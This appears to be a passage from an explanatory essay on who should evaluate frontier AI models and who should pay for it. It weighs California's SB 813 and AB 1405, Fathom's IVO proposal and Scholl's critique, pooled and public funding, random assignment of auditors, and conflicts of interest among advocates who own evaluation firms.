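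Some of Fathom's arguments would also bring evaluators more business if accepted. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* concludes that evaluation has to be continuous, because an AI system can respond differently to the same request and may behave differently a month after passing its evaluation. The technical point is sound, and Kalkar and colleagues agree that each updated version of a model needs a new review. They also cite a Fathom survey in which 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, but Fathom promotes the policy and so is not the ideal organisation to measure its popularity.

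Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark laid some of the groundwork in 2023, when they described a similar system of licensed private regulators, according to Scholl. Anthropic would be among the companies assessed, so Clark would have an interest in making the system tolerable to developers. Their plan was tougher than Fathom's in one respect, because a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer without ending the relationship and losing the income from it.

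Shea Brown, the founder and chief executive of the auditing firm BABL AI, testified for AB 1405 before an Assembly committee, as the firm announced on its website. He also represented the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Brown had a commercial interest in the bill because the register could help an established firm by keeping less careful competitors out of the market. He appeared under his company's name, so legislators could at least allow for that interest, whereas Hendrycks introduced himself to them only as a researcher and the head of a nonprofit. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, endorsed both bills in a letter to Bauer-Kahan.

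Kalkar and her co-authors also have an interest. They work for organisations in the evaluation field, including Humane Intelligence, a public benefit corporation, and they want IVOs to assess ordinary businesses that use AI as well as frontier developers, which would make the market much bigger. But they also argue that many AI tools need no independent check, that lawmakers should decide which ones do, and that IVOs should not decide which risks call for regulation.

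This last proposal addresses the problem of advocates who own evaluators more directly than anything in the two California laws. An IVO could report that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, and elected officials would decide whether the danger justifies a new law. The IVO's owners could still campaign as private citizens, but they could not use its official status to add their own concerns to the list of risks that developers must pay to have checked.

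SB 813 may allow a safety expert who owns part of a testing company to help write the criteria that the company would later have to meet. The agency must set up working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria for designation, and their members must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts". The law does not require members to disclose their financial interests or to stay out of decisions that would affect those interests, although other state ethics rules might. Critics feared that Hendrycks would gain this kind of influence through SB 1047, but that bill barred members of its Board of Frontier Models from having a financial interest in the companies the board regulated.

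### Freedman and Scholl

Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants to separate technical questions about AI from political ones. Under his plan, the government would decide what safety results AI developers must achieve and license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to check whether they had. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would get some protection from lawsuits. An IVO that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. Freedman argued that this could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics.

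He has a good point about expertise. Legislators cannot keep rewriting a law as models change, and officials may not have the skills to test a new model for biological misuse. If the government specifies only the result, such as a model that doesn't help a novice grow a virus, IVOs can compete to find better ways to measure it. Scholl acknowledges that the idea has "a certain elegance".

In his reply, Scholl doubts that facts can be kept apart from politics, since vaccines are safe and still became a political issue. His main objection is that IVOs would have an incentive to check only the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and cost. Suppose two licensed IVOs offer to certify a model. One needs eight weeks and charges $2 million, while the other needs two weeks and charges $500,000. Both certificates give the same legal protection, so a developer that wants to launch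 next month will choose the second. The first IVO then has to cut its testing or lose its customers.

Freedman's plan relies on the threat of losing a licence to prevent this. Scholl replies that the government also certified credit rating agencies before 2008, and certification did not prevent inflated ratings. Governments have also been reluctant to destroy large accounting firms, because so few are left. They might likewise hesitate to shut down one of three IVOs able to test for biological misuse.

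Customers could in principle demand stricter testing. Scholl observes that people who buy a building usually want a strict fire code because they don't want the building to burn down. But some buyers of AI might prefer a lightly tested product with more features, since much of the harm from an accident or attack would fall on other people. A company that licenses a model to speed up its drug research would not suffer most of the harm if a stranger used the same model to make a pathogen.

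His criticism is strongest where certification brings a large legal benefit and the developer picks the certifier, so it is a better argument against SB 813's early versions than against the law that passed. That law grants no immunity and doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. A developer would therefore hire a California IVO mainly for credibility, and would gain little from hiring one with a reputation for leniency. Illinois's audits and the FRONTIER Act fit his description better, because developers that have to obtain an audit may want the cheapest acceptable one. The severity of the problem will depend on who chooses the auditor and how closely officials check the work.

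### Who should pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay, as both California laws allow. This costs taxpayers nothing and gives the developer a strong reason to provide technical help. However, the evaluator remains under pressure to be lenient.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. A company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In July 2025, when they wrote, that was $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies, about what a large listed company pays for its financial audit. Contributions would grow with the industry, so a developer that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million.

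An evaluator that published a harsh report could then still get work from the fund. But a developer might refuse to let it test the next model, so pooled money would have to come with guaranteed access. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum would supply the first money and bring the founding members together. The Forum is the developers' own body, so together they could gain some of the influence that each would give up. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, proposes that governments contribute too. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled funding, although it pays Accenture directly.

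Governments could instead pay for all evaluations. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, distinguishes tests developed by governments alone, by governments with contractors, by outsiders with grants, and by AI companies. Under the first two approaches, the evaluator depends on officials and their budgets rather than on the developer's money. Officials might prefer reassuring results if they want to attract AI companies, or alarming results if their government has just passed a strict law.

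Random assignment changes who chooses the evaluator and can be combined with any source of funding. It was one of four changes in the Gujarat experiment, where a central pool also paid the auditors. Scholl's objection that random assignment removes the reward for being a better evaluator applies less if the government ranks evaluators by accuracy and drops the worst from the draw. Such a ranking would be difficult in biology, where nobody can easily establish which evaluator was right.

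| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Whom the evaluator may want to please | Effect on an advocate who owns part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | The developer | The developer | He gains if a law increases demand, but the company must keep its customers happy |
| Pooled fund | The fund's managers | Whoever controls the fund | He gains if the fund grows, and more if he has influence over its choices |
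| Government pays | A public agency | Officials | He gains if officials become more worried and spend more |
| Random assignment | Chance, from an approved list | Whoever controls the list | He cannot win extra customers, but gains if fewer rivals qualify |

The last row matters more than it may seem. Suppose developers need 20 audits a year and the state assigns them at random among ten listed firms, so each firm can expect two. If one firm's owner sits on a working group and persuades it to adopt a criterion that only four firms can meet, including his own, his firm can expect five audits, even though the draw is still fair.

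Changing how evaluators are paid can protect their reports from developers' influence, but dealing with owners who campaign for laws would require rules for the campaigners themselves. A legislature could ask witnesses and sponsors to declare any stake in a company that might sell what a bill requires, and an agency could keep people with such a stake out of the groups that decide who qualifies as an evaluator. If the Assembly committee had asked Hendrycks to declare any such stake on 2 July 2024, its members would have known about Gray Swan two weeks before it launched.
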